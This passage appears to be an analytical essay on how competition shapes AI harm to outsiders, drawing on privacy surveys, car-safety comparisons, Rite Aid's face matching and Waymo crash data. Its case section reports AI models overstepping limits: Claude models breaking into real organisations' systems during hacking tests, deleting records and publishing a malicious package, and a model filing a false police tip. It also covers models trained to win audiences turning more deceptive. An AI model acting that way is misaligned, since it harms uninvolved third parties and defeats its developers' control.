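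The comparison with crash tests is apt but doesn't entirely support the argument, because a car's barrier-test rating covers only the people inside it. Someone who gets past an AI model's safeguards often wants the harmful answer, so the safeguards mostly protect other people. Publishing the safeguards' failures helps those people only if buyers, who may not be at risk themselves, prefer the model with fewer failures. WIRED reports that more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Claude, but that figure doesn't show how many chose it for safety, or whether they were concerned about their own safety or other people's.

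Surveys give a better idea of what buyers want. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each person chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, and could also take neither. The plans differed in price, whether people at the company reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Because Zou varied these features independently, the choices show how much each of the last three changed what people would pay.

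| Feature | Value to the average user, per month |
|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

Respondents valued avoiding human review at $15.24 a month for tasks they considered highly sensitive, compared with $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive. Price still mattered most, and they gave it as the main reason for 38% of their choices.

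More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed, so they couldn't reward a developer for leaving their conversations out of training, even though they would benefit. Those who did know used more of the available protections, such as temporary chats and deleting their history, and knowing made a bigger difference than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale.

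The answers also depend on the question. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that Americans were unwilling to give access to their chatbot history even in exchange for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. Zou's figure of $11.20 is much smaller, but the two surveys asked about different uses of the data, and people may demand more to give up their privacy than they would pay to get it. Neither survey involved real purchases. Zou, who works at the technology vendor Profound, describes the dollar figures as relative values and suggests checking them against what happens when a company launches a privacy feature or changes a price. Duong and Scott did something similar when they checked car safety awards against sales.

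All the features in Zou's experiment protect only the customer, so the study can't show whether people would pay to protect anyone else. Another experiment could easily include a feature that protects others, such as a check that stops the assistant from helping with scams, and compare its value with that of privacy.

The most popular feature, privacy, might even work against outsiders. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies frequently disable accounts they find engaging in criminal activity. If it takes human reviewers to spot a customer planning a fraud, removing the reviewers would shift harm, because honest customers would gain privacy while the fraud's targets became less safe. If automatic monitoring catches the same fraud, customers can have their privacy without making anyone else less safe.

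Advertising safety is also awkward. According to Fortune (2026), airlines once kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am nevertheless ran a campaign in the 1980s insisting that it was safe, during a period of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn said the bombing finally convinced the industry to stop using the word "safe". An AI company that wanted credit for protecting strangers would have a similar difficulty, because it would first have to tell customers that its product could hurt people.

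### Reputation and conscience

Customers might still punish a company for harming other people if they hear about it. In the earlier example, even a modest reaction would prevent most of the avoidable loss. If bad publicity raised the share of outsiders' harm that the developer bears from 0.04 to 0.16, the developer would double its spending on their safety from 2 to 4, and the harm would halve from 50 to 25, even though outsiders would still count for much less than customers. Legal liability could raise the share in the same way.

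Concern for its reputation gives a company less reason to prevent harms that are harder to trace to it. A chatbot that insults a customer leaves a transcript with the company's name on it, but someone who loses money to a convincing email may never learn that an AI system wrote it, let alone which one. Bengio and colleagues add that developers often don't disclose the safety problems and internal test results they know about.

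Zou's findings on trust suggest another weakness. Of Claude's users, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but hadn't used it. If using a product creates trust, then trust depends heavily on users' own experience of it, and they may have no idea how it affects anyone else. Zou points out that the gap could also arise because people who already trust an assistant are more likely to try it.

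Trust doesn't guarantee a large market share either. Among people who ranked both assistants, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for 7%. Price, habit and an early start may matter more than trust, and the people who ranked both are not typical of all users. But a company deciding whether to delay a product for more testing would notice that the assistant ranked higher by most of these people had far fewer users.

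Some buyers and employees care about strangers for their own sake, and Korinek and Balwit argue that economists often underestimate this. The people who develop AI share a sense of what is ethical, which limits what their companies build, and many companies have written ethics codes or set up ethics teams. Consumers can boycott a company whose conduct they dislike, and shareholders can pressure it. A developer run by a perfect altruist would count all the harm to outsiders as its own, so k would be 1.

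Buyers' ordinary concern for others can fall well short of covering a safeguard's cost. Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $2 million a month and prevent $5 million of harm to outsiders. With a million subscribers, the company would need $2 a month from each to cover the cost. If each would give up only 50 cents a month to protect strangers, the company would recover a quarter of the cost and lose money on the safeguard, even though it prevents more harm than it costs. Even subscribers who would pay $2 if everyone did may see little point in paying alone.

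Staff can have more influence than individual buyers because there are fewer of them and they are harder to replace. But Korinek and Balwit note that social norms affect a corporation only through the people who work for it, and conclude that norms are not enough without laws. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers at leading AI companies probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety, and describes the companies' competition as a "race to the bottom". It proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes as a remedy.

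### When people adopt a harmful technology anyway

A more general argument for optimism is that people tend not to use dangerous things. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gave the example of flying in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If the risk of a crash outweighs the value of the trip, people will stay at home. If it doesn't, they will fly and be better off on average, even though some will die. Either way, aeroplanes don't make the world worse. An unsafe technology can make the world worse only if its accidents mostly hurt people who don't use it.

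The smaller the share of a technology's harm that falls on its users, the more total harm they will tolerate. Suppose a technology is worth v to its users before counting any harm, and does total harm D, of which a fraction f falls on the users themselves. They will use it as long as fD is less than v, but the world is worse off whenever D is greater than v. People will therefore adopt a technology that does more harm than good when D is between v and v/f. If users bear all the harm, f is 1 and this can't happen. If v is 10 and users bear half the harm, they will tolerate total harm of up to 20. If they bear only 4% of it, they will tolerate up to 250.

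Garfinkel accepted that outsiders' losses could make a technology harmful overall, but worried less about accidents than about technologies that do harm while working properly. The more accidents a technology causes, the less anyone wants to use it, and everyone has some reason to help fix it. When a technology works perfectly and still hurts other people, its users have no such reason, so f is zero in the algebra and they will tolerate any amount of harm.

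This matches the difference between direct and social alignment. An AI agent that deletes its user's files is failing its operator, so competition should help to fix it. But an agent that effectively floods a small company with complaints on its user's behalf is working as its user intends. Even if the market steadily removes accidents, a growing share of the remaining harm may therefore come from products that do what their buyers want.

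Another participant in the thread replied that competitive pressure can outweigh the reluctance to use something unsafe. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air to be ready for an attack, although its officials knew there could be accidents. One crashed in Greenland in 1968. There was no nuclear explosion, but the people living nearby had borne a risk they could do little about.

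The answer was that several conditions must hold together: the technology must bring its users large benefits and little danger, it must put other people at considerable risk, and its safety must improve only slowly. Nuclear weapons are unusual because they may protect a country from invasion, which makes it willing to accept very high risks. They are also hard to make safer, since keeping them ready for use makes a mistaken launch more likely. The two sides broadly agreed on this, and also that it is harder to see how ordinary, gradual uses of AI could lead to a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Smaller harms can occur under much weaker conditions. A product used for fraud, for example, can benefit its user at little personal risk and still leave society as a whole worse off.

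Competition also affects the first of these conditions, because one user's gain may be another's loss, as with bargaining agents. The aeroplane argument then fails even for a technology whose accidents hurt only its users, since each company may accept a risk of accidents just to avoid falling behind.

Developers face the same pressure when they decide what to release. Bengio and colleagues warn that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and that governments may make similar compromises if they think other countries are not taking precautions. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long term. Customers may punish a developer for skipping tests that would have protected them, but a developer that skips tests that would have protected other people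 saves time and may lose very little.

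## AI harm to outsiders, and how much of it comes from protecting customers

AI systems harmed outsiders in several well-documented ways in 2026. To tell whether competition over customers' safety contributed, we need to look at what each harmful feature did for the customer. Skipping a test that would have protected strangers makes no customer safer, so it is neglect rather than harm shifting.

### A test for harm shifting

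A feature shifts harm if it lowers the customer's risk but raises the risk to outsiders, and if removing it would raise the customer's risk.

The condition about removal is needed because a feature that works on its own can add nothing to a product that already has other protection. Suppose a shop loses $1,000 a month to theft. A guard alone would cut the loss to $400 and cameras alone would cut it to $600, but the guard stops everyone the cameras would have stopped, so with both the loss is still $400. If the cameras intrude on the neighbours' privacy, the shop could take them down without losing any more to theft. Similarly, extra weight in an already heavy pickup adds little protection for the people inside.

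It also matters whether the same feature both protects the customer and harms outsiders. An assistant might guard its user's passwords and also write convincing scam emails, but weakening the password protection wouldn't stop the scams.

Risk here means the chance of a loss, such as an injury, a theft or a lawsuit. A feature that saves the customer time or makes them money doesn't count as protection. If it did, every profitable fraud would count as harm shifting, and the term would be useless for describing safety.

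Competition rewards the feature only if a seller would lose customers by removing it. Ford's tracking devices in Mexico, for example, shifted harm but did not visibly increase the company's market share. Competition can also reward a harmful feature that protects nobody.

### Intrusions during developers' tests

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. Each test gave the model a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to retrieve from it. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

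Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. It took login credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data, and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model then entered more of that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

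OpenAI had this problem too. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested Mythos 5, and in nine of the 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

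Some of these organisations may well use Claude in their own work, but they had no part in the tests, so they were outsiders. The harm to them was neglected harm, because the open connection did nothing to protect customers. Anthropic had meant to run the tests without it, so closing it would have spared the outsiders and left the tests just as useful. Anthropic also ran the models without some of the safeguards in its released products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do unrestrained. It found that the safeguards in Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

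AISI's test is a harder case, because AISI deliberately gave the model internet access. A realistic test may reveal more about a model, which helps developers choose better safeguards. If AISI would have learned less without internet access, the organisations that Mythos 5 affected were bearing a risk for other people's protection. But better safeguards against hacking would protect outsiders at least as much as customers, and AISI, as a government institute, isn't competing for sales. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

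The models' own conduct also contributed. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. Its researchers later reran parts of Mythos 5's attack with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had changed its view and concluded that the models had been reasoning towards a convenient answer and had been reckless, meaning that they kept pursuing a task even when it could cause harm.

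Users value a model that keeps going when a task gets difficult, so competition could reward persistence that becomes reckless in the wrong setting. That persistence would be useful to customers, but it wouldn't protect them, and its usefulness may not require the recklessness. In a replica of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the replica really was a simulation, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that it was. Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training, although more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning.

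### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the tip form. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank.

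The tip went to the site's spam folder and never reached the police. If it had, it could have wasted detectives' time, raised a family's hopes or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The police department said in a statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms and getting around a fee or access restriction to reach data. The company judged that all of them had minimal impact and attributed most to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Getting around a fee might at least save a user money, but an invented murder tip helps no one, so a check before submission would not have made any customer less safe. This is also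 neglected harm, which competition gives a developer no reason to increase.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, nearly 12 weeks later. The two hacked organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found the fourth intrusion only in August, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. A developer that doesn't look for such incidents may never be held responsible for them.

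### Sexualised images made with Grok

The models in the intrusions and the false tip did things nobody had asked for, but Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, harmed people by doing what its users requested. Starting December 29, 2025, users of the social network X could have Grok alter photographs of real people, and many asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

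Grok made and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children (*Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days*, The Star, 2026).

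The nonprofit's estimate comes from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in that period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65%, as sexualised. With a sample that large, chance alone would change the total of 3 million by only about 1%. The figure for children is less precise because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. Allowing for chance, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in classifying the images could cause larger errors than chance in both figures. One person may also appear in many images, so the number of images doesn't measure the number of victims.

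The people in the photographs were outsiders even if they had X accounts, because closing an account in protest would not stop others from using their pictures. Grok's users got entertainment, sexual gratification or a way to humiliate somebody, none of which protected them from a risk. Removing the feature would not have made any user less safe, so the harm does not meet the test for harm shifting and counts as neglected. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, Grok was directly aligned with these users but not socially aligned.

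xAI may have gained business from an image feature that people used to undress others in pictures. Newswav reports that X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical limits on undressing people on January 14. A paywall reduces the number of people who can abuse the feature, and payment details may make them easier to trace, but it also gives anyone who wants the images a reason to subscribe. The Star reported that non-subscribers could still undress people in images after the January 9 restriction. The published estimates count images, not subscriptions, so they can't show whether xAI gained any business.

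Outsiders had no purchases to withhold, so they turned to the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reports that the British member of parliament Jess Asato asked the High Court in July to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. A European Union ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that existing EU rules should have helped to prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs new rules or better enforcement of the ones it has.

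### Shoppers wrongly flagged as thieves

Systems that screen people for theft or fraud are more likely to pass the test, because their buyers pay for protection. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, the company used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble.

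According to the FTC, Rite Aid's facial recognition system produced thousands of false matches. Employees who trusted them followed shoppers around the store, searched them, accused them in front of friends or family, or called the police. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. Rite Aid was the system's customer, so shoppers were outsiders to that product even though they were customers of the store. They could have gone to another pharmacy, but Rite Aid did not tell them it was using the system.

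An invented example shows how a shop's face-recognition system can shift harm to outsiders. The software scores how closely each face resembles a photograph in its database, and the shop chooses the score that triggers an alert. Suppose 200 known thieves and 100,000 other people visit a chain's shops in a month. The chain saves $50 for each thief the system recognises. Each false alert costs the chain $2 in staff time and causes the wrongly accused person distress and lost time valued at $40.

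| Setting | Thieves recognised | Other people flagged | Net benefit to the chain | Cost to people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 100 | $4,800 | $4,000 |
| Loose | 160 | 1,000 | $6,000 | $40,000 |

The chain gains $1,200 by choosing the loose setting, and innocent people lose another $36,000. Going back to the strict setting would let more thieves through, so the loose setting meets every condition for harm shifting. Competition could also reward the loose setting, because a company selling such software can advertise how many thieves the software catches, and the shops that buy it will notice missing stock more readily than a stranger's humiliation.

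If better photographs in the database cost $3,000 a month and halved the false alerts at the loose setting without missing any thieves, the chain would save only $1,000 in staff time. It wouldn't buy them, even though the people it wrongly flags would save $20,000. This second harm comes from neglect, because the poor photographs don't protect anyone.

Much of the FTC's complaint concerned failures of this second kind. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid used blurry, low-quality images, did not test the system's accuracy before installing it, and did not track how often it was wrong. Correcting these failures would probably have made the system better at catching thieves too. The case did not establish how much theft the system prevented, so it is likely but not proven that some of the false accusations were a side effect of protecting the stores.

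Rite Aid disputed the allegations about facial recognition but settled, agreeing not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. The company was already in bankruptcy when it settled. It filed again in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October, well before the ban was due to end.

### Models trained to win an audience

A shop that wrongly accuses a visitor gains nothing from the mistake itself, but a seller may mislead visitors because it works. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training AI models to win over an audience also makes them more deceptive.

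El and Zou gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three writing tasks: sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

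The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o checked the messages for deception. In the sales task, it looked for pitches that might count as unfair or deceptive under American law. In the other two tasks, it looked for figures that did not appear in the source. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Contests won against untrained version | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
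|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows and fell in the last. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another said a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article had reported at least 78 deaths.

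The paper reports these changes as relative increases, which can make small numbers look large. Qwen's 188.6% rise on social media is substantial, from 17 posts in 1,024 with an invented figure to about 49. Llama's 14% rise on the sales task is only about three more pitches in 1,024. When El and Zou ran the same check three times on the untrained model's pitches, it flagged between 18 and 26 of them, so a difference of three could easily be noise. The paper's summary also pairs that 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales from the other training method. With text feedback, the gain was 5.9 percentage points.

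El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading sales pitches still rose, by 18% on average. Populist language in campaign statements also rose, but invented figures in those statements did not change on average. The effect therefore seems to depend on both the task and the audience.

The customer here is the seller, candidate or person posting who uses the AI system to write, and the outsider is their audience. A shopper is the seller's customer but did not buy the AI system that wrote the pitch, just as someone bargaining with another person's AI agent did not buy that agent. The audience has some influence because training rewards the messages it prefers, but it can only reject a false claim that it recognises as false.

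Misleading the audience raises the seller's income without lowering any risk the seller faces, and it may increase the risk of a lawsuit. So the deception in this experiment doesn't meet the test for harm shifting, although competition rewarded the training that produced it. If real markets work the same way, competition can hurt outsiders without making customers safer.

A simulated audience can't show how often real markets would work this way. The simulated shoppers never received the product, so they could not return it, write a bad review or avoid the seller next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims. GPT-4o mini may also have preferred messages that resembled its own style. A useful experiment would let the audience discover the truth after choosing, and train the model on the audience's later decisions as well.

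El and Zou tested one result with real people. In 925 choices between pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models, people preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. Only 38 people judged 49 products, so the choices weren't fully independent and the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent choices. It also shows only that the training made the pitches more persuasive. Participants weren't told which claims were false, and the check for deception found none in most of the pitches.

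### Developers' written rules about other people

Developers can also tell their models directly to consider outsiders. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec.

Anthropic's constitution distinguishes the people Claude works for, including users and the businesses that build products with it, from everyone else. Claude takes instructions only from the first group, but it should still care how its actions affect others. When it negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. When deciding whether to help with something, it should weigh the benefits against the harm to people inside and outside the conversation, considering factors such as how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether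 they consented, and whether Claude would cause it directly. A few prohibitions, including one on sexual material involving children, apply whatever the benefits.

The December 2025 Model Spec relies more on a ranking of instructions. OpenAI's own rules take priority over those of the business using the model, which take priority over the user's. Some of OpenAI's rules protect outsiders, and users can't override them. These include bans on sexual content involving minors and on helping with weapons of mass destruction. Within such limits, the model should help users pursue their own aims and not act as an enforcer of law or morality. When it acts as an agent, it should try to avoid unexpected side effects.

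Suppose a user asks an agent to book tables at five restaurants and then cancel four at the last minute. The user gains some flexibility, and four restaurants lose business. Claude's constitution calls for weighing the restaurants' losses against the user's convenience. Under the Model Spec, whether the agent should comply depends more on whether a rule covers this kind of side effect. A model following either document might suggest booking fewer tables, but neither document specifies how large a loss to an outsider must be to outweigh a given benefit to the user.

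Written rules also work only if they change what models do. More than two months after Anthropic published the constitution, Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it recognised as real. El and Zou instructed their models to stay faithful to the facts, but the models still became more deceptive. A company can enforce some rules without relying on the model's judgement. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models to write campaign messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the same kind of training for sales pitches and social media posts.

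### Which cases pass

The table applies the test to each case. The face-matching system has two rows because its alert setting and its poor photographs cause harm for different reasons.

| Source of harm | Lowers the customer's risk? | Would removing it raise that risk? | Raises outsiders' risk? | Does competition reward it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access left open by mistake in hacking tests | No | No | Yes | No | Neglected harm |
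| False police tip | No | No | Yes, slightly | No | Neglected harm |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | No | No | Yes | Possibly | Neglected harm |
| Loose setting for face matching | Yes, if it prevents theft | Yes, if it prevents theft | Yes | Possibly | Harm shifting |
| Poor photographs for face matching | No | No | Yes | Only by saving money | Neglected harm |
| Deceptive messages to an audience | No | No | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Neglected harm |

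Only the loose setting for face matching harmed outsiders as a result of protecting customers, and for Rite Aid that depends on whether the setting reduced theft, which the FTC's case did not measure. Most of the harm in these cases therefore came from neglect. But these cases drew attention and aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all AI harm comes from protecting customers.

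Harm shifting may also be harder to notice than neglect. A flood of sexualised images is obviously a single problem, but someone wrongly blocked by a bank's fraud filter may see only a declined payment and assume it was a one-off mistake. Companies that run such filters could measure the effect by recording, at each setting, how many thefts they prevent and how many innocent people they flag. If requiring stronger evidence before flagging someone would spare innocent people but let more fraud through, the filter is shifting harm. If better data would reduce both errors, at least some of the harm is neglect.

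## When protecting the customer protects strangers too

Some car features protect both the customer and outsiders, as better data in a fraud filter does. Automatic brakes that stop a car before it hits another protect the people in both, while extra weight protects anyone only once a crash happens. Arbelaez (2023), who runs vehicle testing at IIHS, draws this contrast for heavy electric vehicles in *As heavy EVs proliferate, their weight may be a drag on safety*. He wants all new vehicles to have automatic brakes that also recognise pedestrians and cyclists.

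### Preventing a crash and surviving one

Suppose a driver has a 1% chance of crashing in a given year, and a crash would do $20,000 of harm to the driver and $30,000 to other people. The driver can buy brakes that halve the chance of a crash, an airbag that halves the driver's own injuries, or extra weight that halves the driver's injuries but makes other people's injuries a third worse.

| Feature | Driver's expected loss | Other people's expected loss | Total reduction |
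|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $300 | – |
| Brakes | $100 | $150 | $250 |
| Airbag | $100 | $300 | $100 |
| Extra weight | $100 | $400 | $0 |

Each feature is worth $100 to the driver. If the brakes cost $120 and the weight costs $80, the driver buys the weight, although the brakes would do far more good. Competition rewards whichever feature protects the customer most cheaply.

Each feature also makes the other less valuable. Once a car has the brakes, extra weight saves its driver only $50 a year, because the brakes halve the number of crashes. Cheap crash avoidance could therefore weaken the demand for heavy vehicles. Similarly, someone who already owns a heavy car has less to gain from better brakes.

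The same reasoning applies outside traffic. An AI agent that checks the address before sending a confidential file protects both its user and the people named in the file from a leak. Repairing shared software prevents attacks on everyone who installs the update. By contrast, an agent that gets the other party to sign away their right to compensation only changes who pays for a mistake.

Prevention doesn't always help outsiders, though. A car may avoid a truck by swerving into a cyclist, and a burglar alarm can send a thief next door. Some features that work during a crash, such as longer crumple zones, help both sides. The important distinction is whether a feature reduces the total harm or moves it to somebody else.

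A car that hits a pedestrian rarely injures its own occupants, so automatic braking for pedestrians adds little to the occupants' physical safety. Pedestrians benefit mainly because the cameras, sensors and software that detect other cars can also detect people on foot, if the manufacturer makes the effort.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

The largest body of evidence on self-driving cars comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

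| Crashes that injured someone | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | −82% |

An earlier analysis by Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles, found similar reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists and motorcyclists.

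The human benchmark starts from police crash records and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. Waymo then raises the number of injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and risky.

A rough comparison using airbag deployments shows that both Waymo's customers and people in other vehicles are safer than with human drivers, but the customers gain more. Airbags in human-driven cars deploy in 1.06 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's own airbags deploy in 0.05, about 95% fewer. Counting airbags in any vehicle involved, the rates are 1.61 and 0.29. Subtracting the first pair of rates from the second gives the rate of crashes in which only another vehicle's airbag deployed, which falls from 0.55 to 0.24, or by about 56%.

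Rear-end collisions probably explain much of the gap, since they account for nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. A self-driving car can brake for whatever is in front of it but can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

All these figures leave out outsiders who are hurt without touching the car, such as a cyclist who swerves around a stopped Waymo and falls. Waymo excludes these crashes because police data don't count untouched vehicles either, so the omission may not favour its cars. But nobody can tell from these data whether robotaxis cause more or fewer such crashes than human drivers do.

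### Checks by insurers

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for IIHS. Waymo supplied the mileage, about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, but the crashes came from reports that companies must file with the federal government. Those reports include tiny scrapes, so the researchers read the descriptions and counted only the 64 crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

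Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, and three involved cyclists. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but with so few crashes the true rate could be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.7 times the human rate.

The two studies also have different estimates of how often human drivers hit people. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban regions and found 0.08 pedestrian crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark works out at 0.34, about four times as many. At the IIHS rates, we would expect 23 pedestrian crashes and 14 cyclist crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had 7 and 9 that injured someone. The reductions shrink to 69% and 34%, and the second could easily be due to chance. This comparison understates Waymo's benefit, because Waymo drives on busy city streets and the IIHS rates cover entire metropolitan areas. It still shows a benefit to pedestrians,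 but the benefit to cyclists depends on Waymo's adjustments being about right.

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed. That makes the overall injury rate look better, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. It doesn't affect the results for pedestrians and cyclists, who are just as vulnerable to an empty car as to an occupied one.

Insurance claims also measure harm to outsiders. A third-party liability claim is a demand for compensation from someone who says the insured driver harmed them, so it reflects responsibility as well as involvement. Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims against Waymo over about 25 million miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo reports 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%.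 The injury result rests on only two claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Some victims never claim and others claim late, but it seems unlikely that a well-known company whose cars are covered in cameras would face fewer claims than its crashes warrant.

### How far the results reach

The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones, so beating it doesn't show that a self-driving car is as safe as a careful person. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Other developers publish little or no mileage data, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates.

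Deaths are harder to assess than injuries. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 271.3 million miles would produce only about six fatal crashes, and Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw conclusions. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, calculated that proving reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

Outsiders also bear the risk from every extra mile robotaxis drive, including the empty ones between passengers. If a robotaxi has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, it does more harm than the car it replaces only if it drives more than 5.6 miles for each mile replaced. For cyclists, on the harsher IIHS benchmark, the limit is about 1.5 miles. A robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey replaces no driving, so it adds some risk however safe the car is. Waymo argues that total traffic would have to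 grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, but that doesn't follow from its own figures, because the threshold depends on which trips its cars replace.

Robotaxi companies have unusually strong reasons to protect strangers. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a car from General Motors' Cruise dragged a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes. Both cars were easy to trace to a company, whereas the victim of an AI-written scam email can rarely tell whose AI wrote it.

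### Passengers or pedestrians

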